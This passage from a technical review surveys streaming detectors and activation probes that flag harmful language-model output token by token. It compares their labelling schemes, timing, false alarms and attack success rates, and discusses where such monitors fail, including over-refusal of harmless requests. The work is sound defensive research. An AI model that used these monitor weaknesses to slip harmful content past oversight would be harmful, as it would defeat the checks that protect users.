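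This conflicts with the labels in the first corpus by Lenin and colleagues, where nearly all the harmful answers were labeled harmful from the first token. Part of the conflict may come from differences between the models that wrote the answers. But even for the same answer, one scheme would label an opening like "Sure, here are the steps" as harmful and the other would not.

### Training every prefix towards the label of the whole answer

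The simplest scheme has no onset at all. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe detectors that Anthropic trained on synthetic text, which language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output detector predicts at each token whether the full output will be harmful, and its target at every token is the label of the full output. If y is that label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens, training minimises

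L(y, p₁) + L(y, p₂) + … + L(y, pₙ),

where L(y, p) is −log p for a harmful output and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Training also includes the usual next-token prediction, to keep the model from drifting too far.

This looks like the mistake that Kavumba and colleagues warn about, where a detector learns that "The" is unsafe because it opens a harmful answer. But "The" also opens harmless answers, and the labels average out. If a fraction q of the training outputs that start with a given prefix are harmful, the average loss at that prefix is

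−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. So with enough varied data, the detector learns a harm forecast, and the scheme gets it without sampling any continuations. The weakness is that q describes the training data. If half of the training outputs are harmful, an uninformative opening word will score about 0.5, although in ordinary use the probability of harm would be tiny.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this system's successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) object to the same effect. If two training texts share a harmless prefix and only one turns harmful, the loss pulls the score towards 0.5 throughout the prefix. For instance, the honey tips for the six-month-old and the six-year-old both start with "Give a six-". A score of 0.5 there is a correct forecast for this pair, even though what the model has written so far is harmless. Cunningham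 and colleagues want the score to judge only the text so far, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

Their detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. Its training labels cover the whole exchange, including the user's input. They made two changes to the training.

The first is smoothing. The probe's raw score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds of harm, which is 0 when the probability of harm is 50% and positive when it is higher. During training, they replace the logit at each token with the average over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray high score cannot make a whole text look harmful. When the probe is in use, they instead take a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

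The second change is a softmax-weighted loss. Writing zₜ for the smoothed logit at token t, they give the loss at that token the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all scored positions in the text, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and they set it to 1.

For example, suppose a text has three scored positions, with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 3. The probe's estimated probability of harm is then about 5% at the first two positions and 95% at the third. The table shows the resulting loss.

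| Label of the whole text | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the text is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for scoring the first two positions as harmless. Softmax weights almost remove this penalty, because the last position has over 99% of the weight and the probe scored it correctly. If the text is harmless, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the one false alarm, and the loss is about three times as large as with equal weights. The probe can therefore give a harmless prefix a low score whichever way the text continues.

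Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Each change reduced the success rate of attacks, and the two together reduced it the most. The combination also worked better than a method from the first system, which gradually replaces each token's score with the highest score so far. Averages over about 16 tokens worked best.

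This is good evidence that the changes make a better detector, because the false-positive rate was the same for every probe. It doesn't show that the probe reacts where the harm is. This is another score for whole texts, since an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point.

Smoothing also works better for some harms than for others. Instructions for making a weapon normally continue for far more than 16 tokens, so averaging loses little. A single slur in an otherwise polite answer could disappear in the average, unless the probe's score also stayed high on the tokens after it. For example, if one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have −3, the average is about −2.2, or a 10% probability of harm.

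### The same answer under each scheme

The answer with the poem, the email steps and the omelette recipe would get very different training targets under these schemes.

| Scheme | Ocean poem | Email steps | Omelette recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (FineHarm) | Harmless | Nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful | Harmless |
| Qwen Team, Lenin and colleagues | Harmless | Harmful from the onset | Harmful |
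| Kavumba and colleagues | Share of continuations that end up harmful | Probably high | Probably high |
| *Kelp* | No label | No label | Last ten tokens harmful |
| Sharma and colleagues | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Harmful, with little weight if the score is low | Harmful, with most weight on the highest scores | Harmful, with little weight if the score is low |

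Only FineHarm's labels allow an answer to become harmless again. The onset labels rest on the assumption that harm starts at one point and that nothing written later can undo it. This assumption is reasonable for bomb instructions, which stay useful to an attacker whatever follows them, but less so for a false statement that the next sentence corrects.

The method by Cunningham and colleagues makes the weakest assumption about where the harm appears. It assumes that a harmful exchange contains at least one stretch the probe can recognise, and that harmless exchanges contain no similar stretches. Training concentrates on whichever stretch already scores highest. Because no label marks which part of the text makes the exchange harmful, that stretch may be the email steps or a turn of phrase that is common in harmful exchanges and rare in harmless ones.

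Harm by omission is difficult to label with any scheme that needs a harmful sentence or an onset. If an answer recommends honey for a child's cough but never mentions the age limit, none of its sentences is harmful, so FineHarm would probably exclude it. An onset at "honey" would be misleading, because a good answer could use the same words up to that point and then add the warning. A harm forecast can represent this case because it stays low while a warning is still likely and rises as the answer approaches its end without one.

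## How early and in what units detectors recognise harm

Streaming detectors flag most harmful answers well before they end, sometimes after only about twenty tokens. This helps developers stop answers early, but it doesn't show that the harm lies where the detector reacts. Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two kinds of mistake to the usual misses and false alarms. A detector can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or react only after the user has seen the harmful part.

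### Stopping after several flagged tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, stops an answer after k high-scoring tokens, even if they aren't adjacent. In one illustration, "look" counts as one of these tokens and the answer stops at "filthy".

With k set to 4, the three sizes of the detector have macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9. On average, the detector stops a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens. It stops about half of harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. In a harmful answer of average length (416 words), 18% is about 75 words, which may be enough to give the first step or two of some instructions.

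As k rises, precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) increases from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers that are flagged) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer service. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, and they make up about 44% of the test data. These figures imply that the detector flags about 15% of harmless answers at the smallest k and 1.5% at the largest. If only one answer in 100 were harmful, the detector would stop more harmless answers than harmful ones even at the largest k.

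The detector responds to some words that are not harmful. One answer begins with a statement that poaching is illegal and continues "However, for those who are determined", followed by a guide. Li and colleagues report that the detector responds to "However". FineHarm's labels mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the detector has probably learned that "However" often comes just before the harmful part.

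The training also builds in an assumption that harm shows up in at least one token. If c is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and m is the highest token score, one part of the training loss is

−log(1 − c + c × m).

This term is large when the answer looks harmful but no token does. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%. But the term also pushes the detector to give some token a high score even when the harm comes from a combination of tokens.

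### Full-response detectors on unfinished answers

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary full-response detectors on FineHarm and ran them on every prefix. All of them did worse on prefixes than on complete responses, and the largest one's performance dropped the most. Its main problem was false alarms, although Li and colleagues argue that such detectors react late because they judge complete text better.

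| Detector or rule | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B full-response detector on complete answers | 92.3% | 6.7% | 92.75 |
| The same detector on every prefix | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.60 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.2% | 2.3% | 97.45 |
| Flag every answer to a harmful prompt | 98.8% | 37.5% | 78.34 |

The scores for the rule in the last row follow from the make-up of FineHarm, not from a detector that Li and colleagues tested. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers and 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones respond to harmful prompts. When run on prefixes, the full-response detector has almost the same scores as this rule. It may not have flagged the same answers, but its scores are what one would expect if it reacted to nearly every answer on a harmful subject, including refusals.

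The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the full-response detector. Li and colleagues chose the best k between 1 and 10 for each detector, and the best for this one was 10, so a larger k might have removed more false alarms.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, found a similar problem with the full-response version of Qwen3Guard. On their test set, StreamSafe, it had an F1 of 95.3 when it read complete answers, but it flagged 45.4% of the safe answers at some point when it read them piece by piece. StreamSafe includes the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, and a model may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it.

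Frequent checks also give a detector more chances to be wrong. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 16 checks would flag about 8% of harmless answers and 160 checks about 55%. Real verdicts on neighbouring prefixes are far from independent, so the rate rises more slowly. Still, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags an answer only after classifying two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial.

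Training a detector for streaming keeps the loss of accuracy small. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the full-response version. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter models have average F1 scores of 81.1 for the streaming version and 83.9 for the full-response version. Harm in reasoning text is harder to detect, and the streaming version detected it within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

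The streaming version also needs much less computation to check partial answers. A full-response detector that restarts from the first token after every 32 tokens of a 320-token answer processes 1,760 tokens in total, while a streaming detector processes each of the 320 tokens once.

### Judging one clause at a time

SentGuard, the detector by Yu and colleagues, classifies the buffered text at the end of each sentence while the language model continues writing. It counts a comma as the end of a sentence, so "For a six-month-old's cough, try honey" would be two sentences. The average sentence is only about 10 tokens long.

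Like most token-level detectors, SentGuard classifies the whole answer so far, together with the user's question. Its unit of detection therefore determines how often it classifies the text, not how much text it uses.

SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences across five benchmarks, and flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers at some point. These figures count its "uncertain" verdicts as unsafe, which favours early detection. The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

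| Benchmark | SentGuard, caught after one sentence | Qwen3Guard, after one | SentGuard, after two | Qwen3Guard, after two | SentGuard, safe answers flagged | Qwen3Guard, safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 64.6% | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 76.5% | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 74.4% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
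| WildGuardTest | 83.45% | 33.80% | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 25.7% | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

SentGuard was faster on every benchmark, and its false-positive rate was never much higher. But the two detectors also differ in their training data, labels and underlying models, so the table doesn't show that sentences are a better unit than tokens.

One experiment suggests that training matters more than the unit a detector checks. Yu and colleagues trained a version of SentGuard only on complete answers but still had it check answers sentence by sentence. On WildGuardTest, it caught 53.9% of harmful answers after one sentence, compared with 83.5% for the version also trained on partial answers. The change in training data alone therefore accounts for about 30 points, while the whole gap between SentGuard and Qwen3Guard is about 50.

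Yu and colleagues argue that this improvement is more than a shift in the detector's threshold, because it persists later in the answer, but a lower threshold would also increase detection there. They don't report how many safe answers the version trained only on complete answers flagged, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to flag any answer, safe or harmful.

Yu and colleagues also ran the full-response version of Qwen3Guard after every sentence. It caught 64.1% of harmful WildGuardTest answers after one sentence, nearly twice as many as the streaming version. Judging at sentence boundaries may explain the difference, but so may the same tendency to overreact to unfinished text, since the full-response version's false-positive rate was 7.9%, about double the streaming version's. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one model on one set of labels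 and varying only how often it gives a verdict.

The detector's size seems to have little effect on how early it recognises harm. Yu and colleagues trained versions with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and on StreamSafe all of them caught about 54% of harmful answers after one sentence and 90% after two. The timing probably depends mostly on the answers and the labels, which come from the same process in the training and test data.

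Checking sentence by sentence does have a practical advantage when the detector is slow. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per verdict, so pausing for each of the 16 verdicts in an average answer would add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues estimate that running the checks while the model writes reduces this delay to 36 milliseconds at ordinary generation speeds, because the model takes longer to write the next ten tokens than SentGuard takes to judge the previous ones.

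### Predicting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues' detector, StreamGuard, forecasts harm at each token. They tested it on 813 harmful answers in which the Qwen Team's annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by then and missed 7.9%. The two had similar false-positive rates on safe XSTest answers (4.5% and 4.6%), so StreamGuard's advantage is small but probably real.

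StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 across six benchmarks, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard and 83.6 for the version that judges full responses. StreamGuard's forecasting therefore recovers part of the accuracy lost by judging a response before it is complete.

Kavumba and colleagues also varied how they made the training targets from sampled continuations. The first row of the table shows their usual method.

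| Training target | Flagged in time | Missed | Safe XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, four models write the continuations | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average score, only Llama 3 8B writes them | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average score, only Qwen2.5 7B writes them | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Every row uses the same test answers, so the harm is in the same place each time. But the share flagged in time varies by more than 12 percentage points, depending on how cautious the target is and which model wrote the continuations. The timing of an alarm therefore depends partly on how the detector is designed.

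StreamGuard also did not need labels at every token. With targets at only about every eighth token, it flagged 93.1% of the harmful answers in time and had the same average F1 of 81.9. This result comes from a single training run, but it is plausible because one more token usually changes the forecast very little.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *FreoStream* that streaming detectors may block a text at the word "overdose" even if it is about preventing overdoses. They add a second check to the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When this detector flags a token, a copy of it with additional training summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the answer as a whole and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

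Wang and colleagues also retrained the first detector to resist jailbreaks better. They tested the system on GPT-4o's answers, excluding outright refusals.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Complete system | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Without the second opinion | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Without the retraining of the first detector | 7.1% | 17.1% |

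The two parts have almost entirely separate functions. The second opinion removed three-quarters of the refusals of harmless requests and increased the share of attacks let through by only 0.5 percentage points. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, it removed just over half of those refusals.

About 40% of the second opinion's training examples come from OR-Bench, and so does one of the four test sets of harmless requests. Familiarity with OR-Bench can't fully explain the drop in refusals, because refusals also fell by at least half on the other three sets. Delay is a larger practical concern. The language model keeps writing during the second opinion, so a harmful answer can continue past the first flag.

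### What sets off an early alarm

If a detector flags an answer after ten tokens, the harm might be in those tokens, or the detector might be reacting to the prompt, to an opening phrase that signals compliance, or to a sensitive topic.

The prompt is an especially easy clue for a detector to learn. Kavumba and colleagues note that every harmful answer in their training data responds to a harmful prompt. Their timing test would not reveal a detector that relied on the prompt, because it counts a flag as on time even at the first token.

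However, the prompt alone can't explain the Streaming Content Monitor's results. Of the harmless answers, 37.5% responded to harmful prompts, but the monitor flagged only 2.3% of all harmless answers. Even if all its false alarms were in the group with harmful prompts, it would have flagged only about 6% of that group. Wang and colleagues likewise found that when a small full-response version of Qwen3Guard read the answer as well as the prompt, successful attacks fell from 55.7% to 30.3% and refusals of harmless requests fell from 26.2% to 17.1%.

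A harmful prompt combined with a compliant opening could explain much more. In FineHarm, harmless answers to harmful prompts average 163 words, less than half the length of harmful answers, and many are probably refusals. A detector could therefore distinguish most of these harmless answers from harmful ones by checking whether they start with something like "I'm sorry" or "Sure".

SentGuard's early alarms also suggest this. It treats a comma as the end of a sentence, so "Sure," counts as a complete first sentence. On WildGuardTest, it typically first flagged a harmful answer after about 22 tokens, when many answers contain little usable advice.

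General-purpose models reacted much later on the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.5, with no special training, judge each answer after every sentence. It flagged 23.4% of the harmful answers after one sentence and 72.6% within six. It also flagged 16.3% of the safe answers, far more than SentGuard did, so a general reluctance to flag answers doesn't explain the delay. SentGuard most likely reacts earlier because it often recognises that an answer will become harmful before the text itself is harmful.

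Sensitive topics also cause early alarms. In the FreoStream results, a streaming detector flagged many harmless answers on such topics, but most of these alarms disappeared once a second model took the likely continuation into account. In those cases, the flagged token contained no harm.

The best way to separate these causes is a matched-pair test. An early version of the detector by Lenin and colleagues mostly failed such a test. StreamSafe's training data contains safe and harmful answers to the same or similar requests, which should make SentGuard less dependent on the prompt. But Yu and colleagues don't report how often SentGuard flags only the harmful answer in a pair, and Li, Kavumba, Wang and their respective colleagues don't report a matched-pair test for their detectors either.

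## What model activations show at each token

The activations at a token also carry information about earlier text, so a probe that reads only the activations at "honey" may detect that the advice is for a baby.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) calls a probe "stateless" if it scores each token using only the activations at that token. A "stateful" probe also uses information from earlier positions, for instance through smoothing, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does.

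The probe that Alfano and colleagues built to detect help with cyberattacks updates a small memory at each token. Its training labels apply to chunks, each of which covers one request, action or explanation. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning before it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The probed model computes its activations from the text, so this result doesn't mean that they contain information missing from the text. The probe learned from over a million labelled chunks, which may explain much of its lead.

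### Whether probes go beyond the words

A probe may not use the context that the activations carry. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this by comparing probes on four models against classifiers given only the prompt text. The probes and classifiers were all trained on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words.

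The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

On types of XSTest prompt that were absent from training, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On OR-Bench, the probes' scores fell to 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier's fell to 0.64, so the lowest-scoring probe was only 0.03 ahead. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts.

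Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes depended more heavily on wording. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts similar to the training data, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure was 83% to 100%.

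The training data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Ordinary instructions are rarely phrased like the requests in a harmful dataset, so a probe can separate the two groups by phrasing alone. Phrasing is much less useful for separating the prompts in XSTest. Activations may contain the relevant context in both cases, but a probe may not learn to use it if a simpler feature is enough to classify the training examples.

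### Averaging the activations of a text

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a detector that averages a model's activations over all the tokens in a text. Linear probes select the most useful averages in each layer, and a small neural network uses them to classify the text. With activations from Qwen3-4B, SIREN had an average macro F1 of 86.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for the guard model built on Qwen3-4B. SIREN had trained on other examples from the same seven benchmarks, which probably helped. It also beat the guard models on a set of reasoning texts outside its training data.

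SIREN learns only from labels for whole texts, but it can score a single token without retraining. Its classifier normally takes activations averaged over a text's tokens. To score one token, Jiao and colleagues give the classifier that token's activations instead. They think this works because the average is made up of token-level safety signals. They show the 250 highest-scoring and 250 lowest-scoring tokens in a word cloud, but don't compare the token scores with human labels.

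That description would be exact for a linear classifier. If xₜ stands for the activations at token t, w for the classifier's weights and b for a constant, then

w · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n + b = [(w · x₁ + b) + … + (w · xₙ + b)]/n.

With a linear classifier, the score of the text is the average of the token scores. But SIREN's final network is not linear, so a text can score high even if none of its tokens does. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, one for honey and one for a baby, and the network flagged a text when both were above 0.4. If the activations were (1, 0) at "honey" and (0, 1) at "six-month-old", their average would be (0.5, 0.5), so the network would flag the text but neither token.

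A linear probe can add up token scores that each already reflect a combination of words, so even a probe that worked perfectly would not show that harm is a sum of separate contributions from words. For example, no fixed word scores can correctly classify the four earlier instructions about honey and breast milk, but a linear probe could if "honey" had different activations after "Never give" than after "Give".

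Averaging also dilutes harm that starts late. If 40 harmful tokens follow 400 harmless ones, they make up only 9% of the average. Still, in Jiao and colleagues' streaming test on reasoning texts, SIREN caught more harmful texts than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard at every delay measured. But all the texts in that test were unsafe, so it gives no false-positive rate. They were also responses to harmful prompts, so the dangerous subject may have affected the average from the start.

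### Looking for the strongest token

*NExT-Guard* avoids this dilution by looking for the tokens with the strongest signal. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that converts the activations at a token into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures a "feature", which often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

To find features related to harm, the method starts with exchanges that have only a safe or unsafe label for the whole text. For each exchange, it records the highest value that each feature reaches at any token, a step called max-pooling. It then gives each feature the score

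s = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts)

and keeps the best features, typically 32. While a model writes an answer, the detector multiplies each feature's value at the current token by s and adds up the results. It stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

The formula favours features that respond to many unsafe texts. A feature with a value of 1 in half of the unsafe texts and 0 everywhere else has a score of 1. A feature with a value of 10 in 1% of unsafe texts and 0 everywhere else scores only about 0.1, although it also never responds to a safe text. The method could therefore discard a feature that perfectly identified dangerous advice about infants, if such advice was rare in the sample.

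*NExT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 84.3 on answers, compared with 77.0 for the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the best detector trained on token labels.

| Benchmark | *NExT-Guard* | Qwen3Guard, streaming |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Average | 84.3 | 77.0 |

The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF. *NExT-Guard* also reports a score of 63.7 there for the full-response version of Qwen3Guard, while Jiao and colleagues report 89.2. The two papers calculate F1 differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, so they probably used different test examples or settings. The results are stronger evidence that a detector doesn't need token labels than that it performs better without them.

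*NExT-Guard* also includes a timing test on 300 answers in which people marked the first token with explicitly unsafe content. The positions of the detector's alarms had a distribution similar to that of the human marks. Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to react earlier. But the researchers chose answers whose unsafe spans were easy to locate, so the test provides little evidence about compositional harm. Similar distributions also don't guarantee that the alarms match the human marks in each answer. If harm starts early in one answer and late in another, a detector that raises its alarm late in the first and early in the second can have the same distribution as the human marks.

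The choice of layer matters more than one would expect if harm were mostly in individual words. F1 was about 20 points lower with features from layer 9 than with features from layer 18. Jiao and colleagues likewise found that the best single-layer probes were in the middle of the model. Early layers may do worse because they combine less information across words, but later layers may also represent single words better.

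### Harmful replies in polite language

*AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for implicit harm, such as dangerous advice in a supportive tone. At each token, it computes three scores from the activations of the model that is writing the answer:

- The hazard score estimates whether the onset of harm is at most a fixed number of tokens away. Its training data comes from FineHarm.
- The support score recognises safe, helpful or calming replies, and lowers the total.
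- The drift score measures whether the activations have moved away from those of the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers. It learns from safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts.

Each of the three scores has 128 weights and a constant, so the monitor has only 387 trained parameters. It can be this small because the language model has already done most of the necessary computation. The monitor smooths the total by adding 30% of the current value to 70% of the previous average.

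The table shows AUROC on a set of conversations (DiaSafety) and a set of personal advice (Harmful Advice), with activations from Qwen3-8B.

| Detector | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard score only | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Hazard and support | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| All three scores | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B streaming | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The full monitor scored an unsafe DiaSafety reply above a safe one about 71% of the time. Its lead over Qwen3Guard was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped on both datasets. On Harmful Advice, most of the improvement over the hazard score came from recognising safe replies. The monitor may therefore detect bad advice largely by the absence of signs of good advice, and no single harmful token could show that absence.

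These AUROC figures use the monitor's score at the end of each reply. With this smoothing, the last ten tokens determine about 97% of that score (1 − 0.7¹⁰), wherever the harm is. The monitor can detect earlier harm mainly because the final activations carry information about the earlier text. A high final score is therefore almost no evidence of where the reply became harmful.

*AERIC* tests early detection separately on harmful requests from HarmBench. The monitor raised an alarm within eight tokens for 57.5% of the requests and within 64 tokens for 64.4%, so most of the alarms came before the answer had much content. The test doesn't check whether the answers were harmful, so a monitor that reacted to the request would do well even if the model refused.

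### The same word in different sentences

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes for different kinds of harm and used some of them to score individual tokens. They put words such as "knife", "weapon" and "immigrant" in neutral, harmful and positive sentences. The score for the same word changed with the sentence, as expected if the activations carry context.

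The scores often changed too little, though. "Weapon" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening knives and "other cooking weapons", and "threat" scored 0.85 in a thunderstorm warning. Some of the highest-scoring words had no clear connection to harm. These included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" for the weapons probe in one layer, and "say" and "top" for the employment-scam probe.

A high probe score at "the" could reflect a dangerous phrase just before it, or it could be noise, which is a real possibility because each probe was trained on only ten harmful and ten ordinary prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were about 90% accurate on prompts similar to the training ones but 65% accurate on other datasets. A heat map of these scores can be unreliable at the word after "chemical weapons" even if it looks convincing at the phrase itself.

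### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe shows that activations correlate with harm, but the model may not use that information when it writes. To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Shah and colleagues first removed the part of the activations that lay along the probes' directions. The share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts barely changed, going from 89% to 91%. They then pushed the activations along the main direction the probes shared. When they pushed strongly enough, nearly all the harmful answers disappeared.

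The model may still use information about harm despite the first result. After the researchers removed a probe's direction, a new probe could still detect the harm with about 87% accuracy, so the model stores the information in more than one way. The second result shows that the direction can change the output, but a strong artificial change to the activations may have effects that the model's ordinary activations do not.

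A probe can also detect the model's decision about whether to refuse instead of the harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. The probe at the formatting token detected harmful requests better, but it followed each model's decision about whether to refuse. The probe at the instruction token depended much less on that decision.

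Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for causal effects by swapping activations between similar prompts. One pair asks how to make "a bomb or other explosive device" and "a cake or other dessert device". They ran a model on the harmful prompt, replaced some of its activations with those from the harmless prompt, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved towards those for the harmless prompt. The effect of a swap is

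|P − Q| − |P* − Q|,

where P and Q are the next-token probabilities for the harmful and harmless prompts, and P* those for the harmful prompt after the swap. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all possible tokens.

Suppose a model starts its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure". It starts with "Sure" with probability 0.2 for the bomb and 0.9 for the cake, so the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If a swap raises the probability of "Sure" for the bomb to 0.5, the distance falls to 0.8, so the effect is 0.6.

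Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive effect as a sign that the replaced part contributes to harmful output. But in this example, the swap makes the model more likely to help with the bomb, so the replaced part was contributing to the refusal. The measure can't distinguish parts that contribute to harmful output from parts that contribute to refusal, and the change of subject from bombs to cakes also affects it.

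The largest reported effects were in late layers and in the last quarter of the prompt. The result for layers is doubtful. If a swap replaces all of a layer's activations with those from the harmless prompt, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from that prompt, so the output should be identical to the harmless one. Yet the reported effects are close to zero in the middle layers and negative in the last, so the swaps probably did not work as described.

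The concentration at the end of the prompt is less surprising, because a model computes its next-token probabilities from the activations at the last position. It also doesn't mean that the last words are harmful. Both prompts in the bomb and cake pair end in "device", so swapping the activations at that word changes only the context they carry.

The experiment also stops at the first token of the answer. To find where in an answer a model becomes likely to give harmful advice, researchers could swap activations at successive points, generate many continuations from each and count the harmful ones.

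## Misinformation: false words and misleading wholes

The error in a false statement can sometimes be located in particular words, such as a wrong date or an invented name. Researchers call false or unsupported content from a language model a hallucination, and several groups have built detectors that mark it word by word. These detectors are useful for invented details, but they have no false words to mark in a text that misleads readers using only true statements.

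### Invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model generates text. They targeted entities like these instead of whole claims because an entity has clear boundaries and a probe can classify it as soon as it appears, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

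To get labels, the researchers collected long factual answers from five models and had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, pick out the entities and check each one. Every token in an entity received the entity's label. Entities were also labeled fabricated if the search found too little information, so some obscure but real names probably have the wrong label. A human annotator agreed with the labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

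Even a correct label can cover too many tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. As training goes on, Obeso and colleagues therefore shift weight from the score of each token in a fabricated entity to whether at least one token in it scores high.

Obeso and colleagues' best probe for detecting fabricated entities had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real entities, the probe caught 72% of the fabricated ones. If one entity in ten were fabricated, an answer with 100 entities would produce about seven correct alarms and nine false ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

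The test also provides little information about position within an entity, because each entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.88 for wrong solutions to maths problems, which contain no invented names, so it probably also detects some more general sign that the model is wrong.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are "relational", meaning that they connect real things in a false way. For example, the person and the drug in "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" are both real, and replacing either one can make the sentence true, since Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and Curie discovered radium. Even in this four-word sentence, the error is in the combination.

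### Where a false span begins and ends

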